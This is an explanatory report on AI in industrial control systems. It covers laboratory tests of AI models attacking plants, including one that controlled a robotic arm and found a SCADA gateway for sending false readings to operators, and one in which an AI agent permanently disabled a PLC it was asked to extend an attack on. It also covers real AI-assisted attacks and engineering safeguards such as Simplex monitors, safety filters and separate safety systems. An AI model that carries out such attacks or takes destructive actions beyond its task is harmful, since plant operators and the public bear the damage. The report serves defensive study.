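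An investigator could label this event prompt injection, data poisoning or a supply-chain attack, depending on which source was corrupted. The outcome would be the same in each case, because the damage depends on a hurried person accepting bad advice. The scenario gives no basis for estimating how likely that is, but it does show that cleaning the corrupted source afterwards would not undo the settings people had already changed.

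### Laboratory tests of AI agents as attackers

Several organisations tested in 2026 whether AI can attack industrial systems, and most of them sell protection against such attacks. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test by the consultancy Booz Allen, which advertises more than 500 OT security assessments in its *OT Cybersecurity for Business*. Forescout and Frenos are also security companies. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026), an Axios article, reports the Frenos results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the exception because it is a government body with no product to sell.

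| Test | AI models | Defences | Help from people | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booz Allen, factory testbed | Frontier models | Firewalls, network segmentation, endpoint security | Network ranges supplied; approval before physical actions | All 8 goals achieved |
| Forescout, one PLC in a lab | Claude Sonnet 4.6, then Claude Opus 4.6 | None between the AI and the PLC | Extensive expert guidance | Control of the PLC, then permanent damage to it |
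| Frenos, attack plans only | 10 unnamed models | None, as nobody carried out the plans | Information about the targets | About 90% success for three models, much less for others |
| AISI, simulated industrial network | Claude Mythos Preview | None | First access to the network | 3 of 10 attempts succeeded |

Booz Allen's testbed in Virginia represented a manufacturing plant, with hundreds of devices, real controllers, a SCADA system and a robotic arm. In one run, an AI model went from breaching the outer boundary to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. If a technician took half an hour to check an alarm, as in the earlier pump example, the attack would be over before the technician finished. In the final test, a model took control of the arm and moved it.

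One model also found a SCADA gateway with open connections to 14 devices, including every programmable controller it had identified. Through the gateway, the model could have sent commands to the controllers while showing the operators false values, combining a direct attack with the false readings described above.

The defences slowed the models or flagged unusual activity. One controller at first refused a stop command, and in one run a local setting blocked a remote motor start. But the models often found another way. They relied mostly on default passwords and the devices' normal communication, as a skilled engineer could have done. Pogorelec says the main change is speed, because a single run combined work that used to take several specialists days.

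The models achieved all eight goals, which shows that they could do each of these things but not how reliably. The 16-minute figure also comes from a single run. The company chose the goals and built the plant, and because it sells defences, it has little reason to publish a test in which the attackers failed. This is still the most realistic of the four tests, because the equipment was real and the defences were switched on.

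*Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) links a Forescout test to water utilities because they use programmable logic controllers, but the target was a WAGO controller in Forescout's own laboratory. Researchers already had a working attack on one model of controller and asked the AI to adapt it to a similar one. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes and cost $535.74, or about $63 an hour, excluding the researcher's time. The AI followed many false leads and needed an expert to redirect it. Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have done the job faster and more cheaply alone.

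When the team asked the AI to extend the attack, it permanently disabled the controller. Forescout considers accidents like this by an authorized agent a more immediate risk than an agent that decides on its own to attack. Disabling the controller would be a failure for an intruder who wants to gather information quietly, but it would still cause an outage at a plant without a spare.

The two tests contradict each other less than they appear to. Booz Allen's models mostly used functions that the equipment already offered, while Forescout's had to exploit a software flaw in a device with no published source code. The second task is much harder, though an attacker who finds a default password doesn't need to attempt it. Opus 4.6 is also no longer among the leading models.

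Frenos tested ten models on planning, giving them information about possible targets and asking them to put together the steps towards a goal. Over 2,520 attempts, three of the models succeeded about 90% of the time. Three others, which Frenos placed at the frontier, succeeded only 17.9% to 31.9% of the time. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, the best foreign one succeeded 36.2% of the time and the best American one 5.2%.

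A plan that looks complete can fail on the first device that behaves unexpectedly, so these rates probably overstate what the models could do in a plant. But Frenos used simple software to guide the models, and its co-founder Harry Thomas thinks a better setup would have raised the scores. Because Frenos kept the models' names secret, nobody else can repeat the test or say which models an operator should worry about.

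AISI's simulated industrial network, Cooling Tower, gives the clearest picture of change over time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack. In April 2026, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it. The model got stuck in the office part of the network, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. By May, a newer version had succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The network had no defenders, and AISI gave the model its initial access.

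The institute's most recent result concerns Zero Energy, a harder network that, despite its name, represents a company's office systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network.

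Zero Energy matters to plants because intruders often enter through the office network, which is where the April model got stuck in Cooling Tower. Getting through that network now looks much easier, at least for someone with access to a leading model without its safeguards. Zero Energy doesn't test whether a model can manipulate a physical process.

### What real attacks show

Attackers have caused physical damage in 2026. Pogorelec reports that within six months they disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and shut down a gas-turbine plant in the UK for four days. Attackers are also using AI against controllers. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors* that the NSA, CISA and other agencies warned in August of attacks on Siemens PLCs in critical US sectors. According to Tom's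 Hardware's *US authorities say Siemens controllers used for water and other infrastructure*, the agencies said the attackers used AI tools to write their attack scripts.

The best-described case ended before it harmed any industrial process. In May, the security company Dragos reported that an intruder had used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to explore the networks of several Mexican government organisations. The AI identified a water-sector management system as a possible route to OT. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the control systems. The AI invented no new method of attack but reduced the time and expertise the intruder needed, as Booz Allen also saw in its laboratory.

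*The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, argues that AI-enabled threats to OT "are no longer hypothetical". The agencies' warning supports that. It is harder to say how much difference AI has made so far, because an attacker who used an AI-written script might have managed without AI. Forescout points out that the attacks on US water utilities reached controllers exposed to the internet and did not require sophisticated methods.

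There is no widely known case of an attacker causing physical harm by deceiving a plant's own AI. This may be partly because few plants let AI control anything important, and partly because investigators don't look for such attacks. Attackers also have easier options. Some controllers can still be reached from the internet with a default password, and while that is true, few attackers will spend 30 weeks poisoning a detector.

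## Limits, fallbacks and human supervision

A plant can prevent physical harm even when a fault or an attack makes its AI wrong, by placing other safeguards between the AI and the equipment. From the outside in, these are the network boundary, limits on what the AI may change, a monitor that can overrule it, and a separate safety system. People supervise the AI and these safeguards, although experiments suggest they do it less well than plant designers tend to assume.

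### Sending data out without letting the AI in

An AI that only forecasts or advises needs the plant's data but not a connection into the plant. CISA and its partners recommend sending the data out through a one-way transfer, with a staging area where operators can audit what leaves. The strictest version is a data diode, an optical link with only a transmitter at the plant's end and only a receiver at the other, so no signal can travel back. An attacker who takes over the AI can still make it give bad advice, but can't use its connection to reach a programmable logic controller (PLC).

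For the hilltop water tank, a model in an outside data centre could recommend a level of 4.6 metres, and an operator would type that value into the SCADA screen. Closed-loop AI can't work this way because it has to send commands directly to the equipment. The plant can instead run the model on a computer inside the control network, so only updates cross the network boundary. The agencies suggest asking suppliers whether their products can run on site without a constant internet connection, and writing into the contract when the operator can switch off the AI features.

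Few plants fully separate their operational technology (OT) from their other networks. *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a Forescout analysis which found that OT devices often share network segments with other company equipment. Forescout sells security products, so it has an interest in such findings. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), a survey of 330 professionals by the SANS Institute, which sells security training, found a similar weakness in remote access. Half of the organisations with an incident reported unauthorised external access, but this is only about 36 organisations, since 22% of the sample had an incident. About 31% had no formal central inventory of their remote access points, so they might not notice one that an AI supplier had added.

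John Strand, who owns a security company, objects that official advice ignores old equipment. In comments that The IT Nerd (2026) published in *New report urges stronger OT security*, he says that some systems can't be isolated without serious operational problems. This is a good reason to make allowances for a 25-year-old controller, but a weak one for giving a new AI product a standing connection, which a plant can refuse without changing any old equipment.

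### Limits on what the AI may change

A PLC that receives setpoints from an AI can apply its own limits. At the water works, the PLC might reject any setpoint outside three to five metres and any change of more than 0.1 metres an hour. It might also return to 4.0 metres if the AI sends nothing for 15 minutes. These rules take a few lines of code, and an engineer can check them without understanding the model.

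Changes to the control program itself need a person's approval, because a new program could remove the limits. If a plant lets AI update control logic, CISA and its partners want it to build in points where a person has to intervene, triggered by a safety threshold, a second sensor or a change in the plant's state. They also want operators to define in advance how poor the AI's output can get before the plant goes back to ordinary automation.

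Fixed limits are easy to check, but they don't change with the state of the plant. Opening an inlet valve fully may be harmless when a tank is half empty and dangerous when it is nearly full. A single limit that is safe in both cases would keep the valve partly closed even when the tank has room.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Run-time assurance checks each command against the current state of the process. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha set out in the 2001 article *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), a doctoral thesis from Sha's group, describes it as combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

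Sha's 2008 paper *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* illustrates the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have a fast program that they cannot prove correct and a slow one that they can. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not add or delete anything, then check that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correctly sorted, however bad the fast program is.

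A plant usually can't check whether a command is the best one, but it can check whether the command leaves the process in a state that a simple controller could still handle. The architecture therefore has four parts: the complex controller (here the AI), a simple trusted controller, a monitor and a switch. On each cycle, the AI proposes a command and the monitor predicts where it would take the process. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule, which in words is:

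command sent = the AI's command, if the predicted next state is in the safe region

command sent = the simple controller's command, otherwise

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal flight software is complex and highly optimised, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal software is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the older laws can stabilise it.

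This arrangement suits AI because the safety argument doesn't depend on how the AI works. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that engineers don't have to repeat the verification when the main controller changes. A plant could retrain its model every night and keep the same monitor. They add that the AI still has to be reasonably good. If the monitor keeps rejecting the AI's commands, the simple controller ends up running the plant and the savings disappear.

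The simple parts must also keep working when the complex one fails. Sha requires that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the monitor or the simple controller, that both run on time, and that the simple controller works correctly under every fault the design allows for. These conditions matter for products that run a learned controller on the same hardware as the ordinary control loops, as Yokogawa's new system reportedly does. The supplier would have to show that a crash or a never-ending calculation in the AI can't delay the other software.

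### Switching early enough

A process can be within its limits but already past the point of recovery. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles an hour, two feet from a wall. It hasn't hit anything yet, but even with hard braking (8 metres per second squared) it would need about 125 metres to stop.

Suppose a process tank overflows at 10 metres, nothing is leaving it, and the level is rising by 0.1 metres a minute. The simple controller responds by closing the inlet valve, which takes four minutes, and the inflow falls steadily to zero as it closes:

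further rise = ½ × 0.1 × 4 = 0.2 metres

If the monitor checks once a minute, it may react up to a minute late, which adds 0.1 metres. The sensor may also read 0.05 metres low.

latest switching level = 10 − 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.05 = 9.65 metres

A monitor that switched to the simple controller only at 9.9 metres would let the tank overflow even if that controller worked correctly. If the level were rising twice as fast, the monitor would have to switch at 9.35 metres, so it has to account for the rate of rise as well as the level.

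For one tank, engineers can work out the safe region in advance. For a plant with dozens of interacting variables, this may be impossible, or the result may be so cautious that the AI can do little. Hobbs and colleagues describe an alternative in which the monitor simulates the simple controller's recovery on every cycle and switches to that controller while recovery is still possible. This needs more computing, and the simulation becomes less reliable the further ahead it runs.

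Switching too early is also a problem, because people turn off safeguards that interrupt them for no reason. The best-documented case is the US Air Force's Auto GCAS, which pulls fighter jets out of dives. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch it off. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. They also had pilots fly towards the ground and start a recovery when they became uncomfortable, then used the results to set the system to act with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

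The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the AI. If it does so as soon as the process is safe again, the AI may repeat its mistake and the plant may switch back and forth between the two controllers, which wears out valves. In Google and Trane's cooling trials, a person had to flip a switch before the AI could resume. This prevents repeated switching, but a brief fault at night could leave the AI off until morning.

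### Safety filters

A safety filter adjusts the AI's command instead of replacing it. It sends the permitted command closest to the one the AI requested. To define what is permitted, engineers choose a number h that measures the remaining safety margin and is zero at the limit. A common rule for controllers that work in steps is:

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(now)

The constant γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, is the largest share of the margin that the AI may use up in one step. For the tank with a 10-metre limit, h is 10 minus the level. At a level of 9.5 metres, h is 0.5. With γ = 0.2:

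h(next) ≥ 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

The next level can therefore be at most 9.6 metres. If the AI's command would raise the level by 0.3 metres, the filter cuts the rise to 0.1. If its later commands are also too large, the filter allows rises of 0.08 metres, then 0.064, and the level approaches 10 metres without reaching it.

This assumes that the inflow can change instantly. If the valve takes four minutes to close, h must also subtract the water that will enter during that time, or the filter may have no command that satisfies the rule.

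Researchers disagree about whether filters or switches behave better. Hobbs and colleagues write that filters need more computing power but avoid the abrupt flipping that switches can cause. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) attributes flipping to filters too, and recommends Simplex for equipment with little computing power and strict timing. Many PLCs fit that description, so a switch is probably easier to add to an existing plant.

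### When the sensor or the process model is wrong

Both methods rely on measuring the current state and predicting the next one. The table shows the true level in the example tank if the AI always raises it as much as the filter permits.

| Step | Sensor and model correct | Sensor reads 0.3 m low | Extra inflow of 0.08 m per step, missing from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.50 m | 9.50 m | 9.50 m |
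| 1 | 9.60 m | 9.66 m | 9.68 m |
| 2 | 9.68 m | 9.79 m | 9.82 m |
| 3 | 9.74 m | 9.89 m | 9.94 m |
| 4 | 9.80 m | 9.97 m | Overflow |
| 5 | 9.84 m | Overflow | Overflow |

With the faulty sensor, the tank overflows while the filter still calculates a margin of 26 centimetres. The proof behind the filter remains valid, but it assumes that the sensor readings match the real tank.

Engineers can allow for a known range of error by adding the worst case to the rule. If up to 0.08 metres of extra water might enter at each step, the filter has to keep h(next) at 0.48 instead of 0.4, and the permitted rise at 9.5 metres falls from 0.1 metres to 0.02. Above 9.6 metres the filter permits no rise, so the plant loses the use of the top 40 centimetres of its tank, but the guarantee holds in the worst case.

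A margin doesn't help if the equipment breaks. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn that a physical failure can change how the plant behaves, so that the original Simplex design no longer works. If the inlet valve jams half open, the simple controller can't close it, however early the monitor switches control to it. Their version adds a monitor for this kind of uncertainty and a backup controller designed to tolerate some faults.

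The monitor should also check its inputs. Hobbs and colleagues recommend tests for missing signals and for readings outside a reasonable range. Auto GCAS doesn't act when a system it depends on has failed, because it could fly the aircraft into the ground if its data on which way is up were wrong. A tank usually has a safer default, which is to stop filling. In a reactor that needs constant cooling, stopping the pumps could cause an accident, so engineers have to choose the default for each process.

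### Why the safety system stays separate

The safety instrumented system (SIS) is meant to act when everything described so far has failed. Its value depends on failing for different reasons than the controls. Suppose control errors, including the AI's, would overfill a tank of toxic liquid once in 10 years, and the SIS fails to act on one demand in 100, which is roughly the boundary between safety integrity levels 1 and 2.

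spills per year = 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or one in 1,000 years

The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. If the AI and the SIS read the same level sensor, and that sensor sticks at a low value once in 50 years, the AI keeps filling the tank and the SIS doesn't act because it gets the same low reading. A spill would then occur about every 50 years, 20 times as often as with independent failures, even though neither system has become less reliable.

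A shared network creates the same problem for security, because an intruder who gets in through the AI could push the process towards a limit and also disable the system that enforces it. In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia reached the safety controllers over the network and installed malware now called Triton, which was discovered after it caused a shutdown. A safety controller is much harder to attack this way if it accepts program changes only when someone turns a key on its front panel, provided that staff don't leave the key in the position that allows changes.

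The AI can be kept separate from the SIS and still see its readings through a one-way link, which must not carry anything back to the SIS. Software can then compare the SIS's level sensor with the one used for control, which would reveal a stuck sensor before the sensor was needed.

An AI optimiser can also weaken a plant's protection without being connected to the safety instrumented system (SIS). If running closer to the limit saves money, the AI may do so and trigger the SIS once a year instead of once every 10 years. If the SIS fails one time in 100, that means an average of one spill every 100 years instead of every 1,000. Plants should therefore count how often the SIS acts before and after they install the AI, and treat an increase as a warning even if every shutdown worked.

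### What people miss when they supervise automation

CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely on AI may overlook problems that the AI fails to detect and may lose the skills to work without it. Experiments in aviation, driving and medicine support this, though none of those described here took place in a plant's control room.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges during a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one.

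The aid could still be worth having. If it catches 95% of events and people notice 59% of the rest, about 2% go unnoticed, slightly fewer than the 3% that people miss alone. But a designer who treated the person as an independent second check would have expected only 0.15% (5% × 3%), about a fourteenth of that figure. As with a shared sensor, the estimate is too low because the second layer depends on the first. To address this, the agencies recommend training operators to check AI output against something else, such as another sensor or the sound of the machine.

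People also need time to take over from an automated system. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control from an automated car when there was no emergency, and they took between about 2 and 26 seconds. Designers who plan for the average would leave the slowest people without enough time. A plant operator may first have to work out which of several systems is at fault.

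Skills don't all fade at the same rate. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact even when they seldom practised it, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as tracking the aircraft's position and recognising a failed instrument. If plant operators are similar, they may still be able to operate a valve but have trouble working out which one to turn.

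More recent evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors in Poland performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before and 22.4% after. The drop appeared within months, but the study didn't assign doctors at random, so something else may have caused it.

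### Running the plant by hand

In the 2026 SANS survey, 15% of respondents said they could keep producing safely by hand for more than 48 hours. This is the most widely quoted figure on manual fallback, and the OT Cyber Coalition repeats it in its November report. According to Zorz, the survey question was about running without central control from SCADA or a similar system.

While 15% said they were fully capable, 34% said they were partially capable, 40% didn't know and 11% gave other answers. Among those who gave a definite answer, a quarter said they were fully capable. These answers are opinions, not test results. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, reports that only 29% of organisations test their resilience plans at least once a year and 16% have never formally tested them. Several of the survey's sponsors sell monitoring tools for industrial networks.

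Hinton also notes that the security chiefs, who were much more confident, answered a different question. The SANS Institute asked them about losing the office network, which is less serious than losing central control of the plant, so part of the gap between the two groups may come from the wording. An older SANS survey, from 2023, found that 56% had documented and practised a plan for reduced or manual operation. Such a plan may cover only a few hours, so the older and newer figures don't show a decline.

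Most AI failures would be less serious than the situation the 15% figure describes. A plant that loses only its AI can return to ordinary automation, with the PLCs holding fixed setpoints, and CISA and its partners want every AI-enabled process to have such a fallback. But the fallback can become outdated. After an AI has run a plant for three years, the old setpoints may not have been updated for new pumps or a larger town. The cooling trials happened to avoid this problem because the old rules ran the plant every other day. A working plant could schedule a day a month on the old controls and a few hours by hand, which would use slightly more energy.

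### Decisions faster than a person

A common objection to human supervision is that a person can't supervise decisions made in milliseconds, which is true of individual decisions. A controller that acts every 10 milliseconds makes 360,000 decisions an hour, and a person who had to approve each one would do so without evaluating it. Protective relays have always opened breakers without human approval.

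An automatic fallback can work instead, as in a case that Hobbs and colleagues describe. In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot passed out in a turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, called three times for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. No person could have saved the aircraft in that time, but people had chosen and tested the manoeuvre years earlier. Pilots can also interrupt a recovery, select a smaller safety margin for low flying or turn the system off.

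The objection therefore rules out human approval as a plant's only protection for a fast process. It is weaker against supervision in general, because people can set the limits, watch for trends and decide whether the AI may resume after a fault.

Which of these a plant needs depends on how long an error takes to cause harm and how long staff need to notice, diagnose and correct it. If the hilltop tank overflows at 5.5 metres and its level is rising from 4.0 metres by 0.2 metres an hour, the operator has seven and a half hours, which is enough if the level reading is right. The level in the process tank rises by 0.1 metres a minute, so the last half-metre fills in five minutes. An operator who needs half an hour to check an alarm can't act in time, so the monitor and the safety system have to act on their own.

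## Testing stages from recorded data to live operation

Safeguards limit the damage when a plant's AI goes wrong, but testing should find most faults before the AI can affect the plant. CISA and its partners advise operators to start on equipment meant for testing, where they can repeat simple simulations quickly, then add realism, including real control devices. The AI should go into the live plant for further tests only after these steps. The table divides this path into eight stages. Later stages are more realistic but slower, and mistakes in them do more harm.

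| Stage | What the AI is connected to | What testers measure | Faults it can reveal | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Recorded readings | Failures caught, false alarms | A model that can't recognise past failures | Effects of the AI's own actions |
| Simulation or digital twin | A software model of the process | Behaviour in rare or dangerous states | Unsafe commands, poor response to new failures | Anything the software model leaves out |
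| Virtual controllers | Software copies of the PLCs | Response to messages and commands | Wrong units or signal names, conflicts with interlocks | Hardware delays and defects |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Real controllers, simulated process | Delay, network load, response to lost devices | Stale readings, crashes | Errors in the simulated process |
| Physical testbed | Real controllers and small-scale equipment | Physical response | Noise, friction, sticking valves | Effects of size, age and site |
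| Shadow mode | Live data, with outputs unused | Match between outputs and later events | Drift, unusual operating states | How people and the process respond to the AI |
| Advisory use | Live data and staff | Staff decisions, downtime, cost | Ignored warnings, blind acceptance | Errors that staff correct without recording them |
| Limited closed loop | Live equipment, within narrow limits | Limit violations, returns to ordinary control | Feedback between the AI and the process | Rare events, behaviour outside the limits |

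### Turning goals into pass marks

The agencies' fictional operator wants AI to warn of generator failures 30 days ahead, cut downtime by 25% and cut maintenance costs by 15%. It also wants false alarms to be "rare", which nobody can test without a number. The cuts in downtime and costs only show after months of use, so the operator also needs pass marks it can check in earlier tests.

Suppose an operator has 40 similar generators and 20 breakdowns a year. A breakdown stops a generator for 100 hours and costs $50,000, while a planned repair takes 40 hours and costs $30,000. Checking a false alarm stops the generator for 10 hours and costs $2,000.

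hours saved = 60 × breakdowns caught − 10 × false alarms

money saved = $20,000 × breakdowns caught − $2,000 × false alarms

Breakdowns currently cause 2,000 hours of downtime and $1 million in costs a year, so the targets are 500 hours and $150,000. With 20 false alarms a year, the AI must catch 10 of the 20 breakdowns to meet the cost target and 12 to meet the downtime target. With 60 false alarms, it must catch 19 to meet both.

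| Criterion | Pass mark | First stage that can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | At least 12 of 20 breakdowns flagged 30 days or more ahead | Replay |
| False alarms | At most 20 a year across the 40 generators | Replay |
| Lost sensor | Screen shows "no assessment" within an hour, never "healthy" | Simulation |
| Delay | New readings assessed within an hour | Hardware-in-the-loop |
| Network load | At most 80% of capacity | Hardware-in-the-loop |
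| Loss of the AI | Generators and their protection keep running; planners return to fixed servicing dates within a day | Hardware-in-the-loop |
| Downtime | At least 25% lower | Advisory use |
| Maintenance cost | At least 15% lower | Advisory use |

The 80% limit comes from the agencies' example, and the other technical thresholds are illustrative. An hour's delay is harmless for a 30-day warning but far too long for a controller.

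### Replay and simulation

In a replay test, the software feeds the AI old readings in their original order, without access to later ones. With five years of records, the operator could train the model on the first three and replay the last two, which contain about 40 breakdowns. The pass mark is then 24. Testers also have to check the records for information added in hindsight. If a technician wrote "worn bearing" after a breakdown but dated the note to when the wear began, the model could score well by using the note.

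Having too few records can make even this stage difficult. In *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2024) tested several attack detectors and found that the need for training data and the difficulty of choosing settings could hold back their use in plants. Choosing settings is especially hard when a plant has only normal data, because there are no attacks to tune against. Two years later, Thapa and colleagues still listed the need for richly labelled data among the obstacles to deployment.

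A simulation can produce failures that the records don't contain, such as a bearing that wears out in 35 days instead of six months. Testers can also remove a sensor or freeze its reading and see whether the screen still shows "healthy". A digital twin is a simulation of one particular installation that engineers keep up to date with data from that installation. Its results are reliable only to the extent that it matches the real equipment.

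### How closely digital twins match reality

The closest published match between a virtual and a physical production line is in *CoFacS* (Lenz, Schachtschneider et al., 2025). It compares a virtual line with five virtual PLCs to a table-top model that moves small plastic cylinders between a warehouse, a toy furnace and a mill. The researchers examined the gripper arm most closely, and over four runs of each version its position sensor readings differed by at most 0.11%. The two versions also behaved almost identically when the researchers removed a cylinder or blocked the arm. But the table-top line repeats a few fixed movements and has none of the heat, wear or chemistry of a real factory.

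A digital twin can be accurate in one condition and poor in another. *MIRAGE* (2026) compares data speeds in a wireless network and its twin. The twin's speed was off by only 1.45% for a device with a clear path to the antenna, but it was 36.5% too low for a device without one. The 1.45% figure is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because the testers sent 50 megabits a second and both networks delivered nearly all of it, which two networks with very different capacities could also do.

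The gap between simulation and reality also depends on what testers measure. *FactoryBench* (2026) describes 1,155 pairs of real and simulated robot runs. The joint angles differed by 3.65 degrees on average and the tool's position by about 13 millimetres, but the median error in the tool's rotation was about 149 degrees. An error that large may come from a mismatch in how the two systems define direction. Whatever the cause, this simulator couldn't test a task that depends on the tool's angle.

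In the Darmstadt heating trial, the simulator of Lademann and colleagues overstated the operating cost of the old control rules by 6% compared with the real plant, and understated the AI controller's by 16%. Part of the discrepancy may come from comparing 90 simulated days with three real ones. But a larger error for the AI is plausible, because training in a simulator rewards behaviour that exploits the simulator's mistakes. One warning sign before the trial was that several calibrated values had ended up at the edge of their permitted range, which suggests that the simulator was missing something or that some measurements were wrong.

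Other controllers have transferred better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) describes one trained entirely in a twin that then heated an occupied house in Madrid from 24 March to 5 April. It kept the rooms mostly comfortable, exceeding the upper limit by less than 1°C in one zone. One of the main differences between the twin and the real house was heat from the sun, which is hard to simulate accurately. Some rooms kept warming after the controller had closed their valves. The worst result in simulation was a bedroom up to 2°C too cold in the coldest months, which the spring trial couldn't test.

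*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites a longer trial by Silvestri and colleagues, who trained a controller on a simplified model calibrated with measured data. Over two months in a real building, it controlled temperature 68% better than the best rule-based controller without using more energy. In simulation, it had used 29% more energy than an ideal predictive controller. Because the two comparisons have different baselines, they don't measure the gap between simulated and real performance, but the trial shows that a simple simulator can be good enough to train a controller for a real building.

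These results give no general figure for the gap, so each operator has to measure its own. *A Lightweight, Open-Source Network Digital Twin Blueprint for IoT-Edge Environments* (2026) sets out a procedure for computer networks that would also work for a generator. The operator first chooses the quantities that matter, a tolerance for each, and rules for discarding failed runs. For example, it might require the median bearing temperature to match within 1°C and the 95th percentile within 3°C. It then runs the same test on the generator and the twin at the same time and compares the full spread of results. A match on a healthy generator is weak evidence that the twin would match a failing one, and the operator may have only a few recorded failures to compare.

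### Virtual controllers, real controllers and testbeds

A virtual controller is a software copy of a PLC that runs the plant's actual control program. CISA and its partners recommend virtual controllers to speed up testing when the physical effects don't matter. For the generator system, testers could check that the AI reads temperature in the right units and that the controller refuses every attempt by the AI to write to it.

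In a hardware-in-the-loop test, a real controller receives electrical signals from a simulated generator. Testers pull out a sensor cable, fill the network to 80% of its capacity and switch off the AI's computer. Some devices keep sending the last good reading after a sensor fails, which a model could mistake for an unusually steady machine. A software-only test might never show this. But using real controllers won't reveal errors in the simulation itself, such as a bearing that warms up too slowly.

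A physical testbed replaces the simulated process with real equipment. *Enabling End-to-End APT Emulation in Industrial Environments* (2026) recommends real devices and processes for research on detecting anomalies in operating data, but uses a digital twin to study how an intruder moves through a plant. This division fits the earlier comparison of water datasets, in which the simulated network had the most consistent readings. According to *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research*, physical testbeds are expensive to build and maintain, so many laboratories combine real devices with simulated ones.

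For the generator system, engineers might fit damaged bearings to a small machine and run it until the bearings fail. They would probably have to overload the machine to finish in weeks, and a bearing that fails in ten days under overload can't show whether the AI would give 30 days' warning in normal service.

### Shadow mode, advice and limited control

In shadow mode, the AI reads live data from all 40 generators, but maintenance planners don't see its warnings. The operator has to decide beforehand when a warning counts as false. If a warning counts as false after 90 days without a breakdown, a year of shadow testing takes about 15 months to run and score. The operator also needs a rule for warnings that suggest danger to people, because nobody should let a generator fail violently to complete a test. One engineer outside the planning team could see the warnings and have the authority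 to intervene.

Shadow mode is a much weaker test for an AI that controls equipment than for one that predicts failures. A generator wears out in the same way whether or not the AI predicts it, so operators can compare the warning with what happens. But if an AI recommends a level of 4.6 metres for the hilltop tank while the PLC holds it at 4.0, the test can't show what would have happened at 4.6.

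In advisory use, the system recommends settings and operators make the changes themselves. *DeepThermal* (2021) describes an early example at Chinese coal-fired power stations, where a screen showed operators the recommended settings beside the current ones. At one station the system used more than 700 sensors and covered more than 70 control variables. Yokogawa and others have since moved learned controllers into closed-loop operation, but advisory use is still a sensible stage before it.

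The generator operator could now measure its savings with a randomised trial, in which planners get the warnings for only half the generators. Each half would have only about ten breakdowns a year, so chance alone could easily hide a 25% improvement or make one appear. The operator could also insert a few false warnings and count how many the planners question, with a supervisor ready to stop the work before anyone takes a generator apart.

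Testing could stop there, since the system only needs to read data. If the operator later lets the AI cut a generator's load by up to 5% when it predicts a failure, a limited trial might cover one generator during day shifts, with an engineer present and a switch that restores ordinary control. This could reveal a fault that replay and shadow mode can't show. Cutting the load may reduce vibration, which leads the AI to withdraw its warning and restore the load, and the vibration then returns. The trial should fail if the load keeps cycling, if the AI exceeds its 5% limit, or if switching it off disturbs the generator.

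### Testing with attack teams

The test covers deliberate attacks as well as accidental faults. For AI in plants, CISA and its partners recommend regular tests by a red team, a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. For the generator system, the red team could falsify vibration readings, tamper with the training records, or try to reach a controller through the AI's connection.

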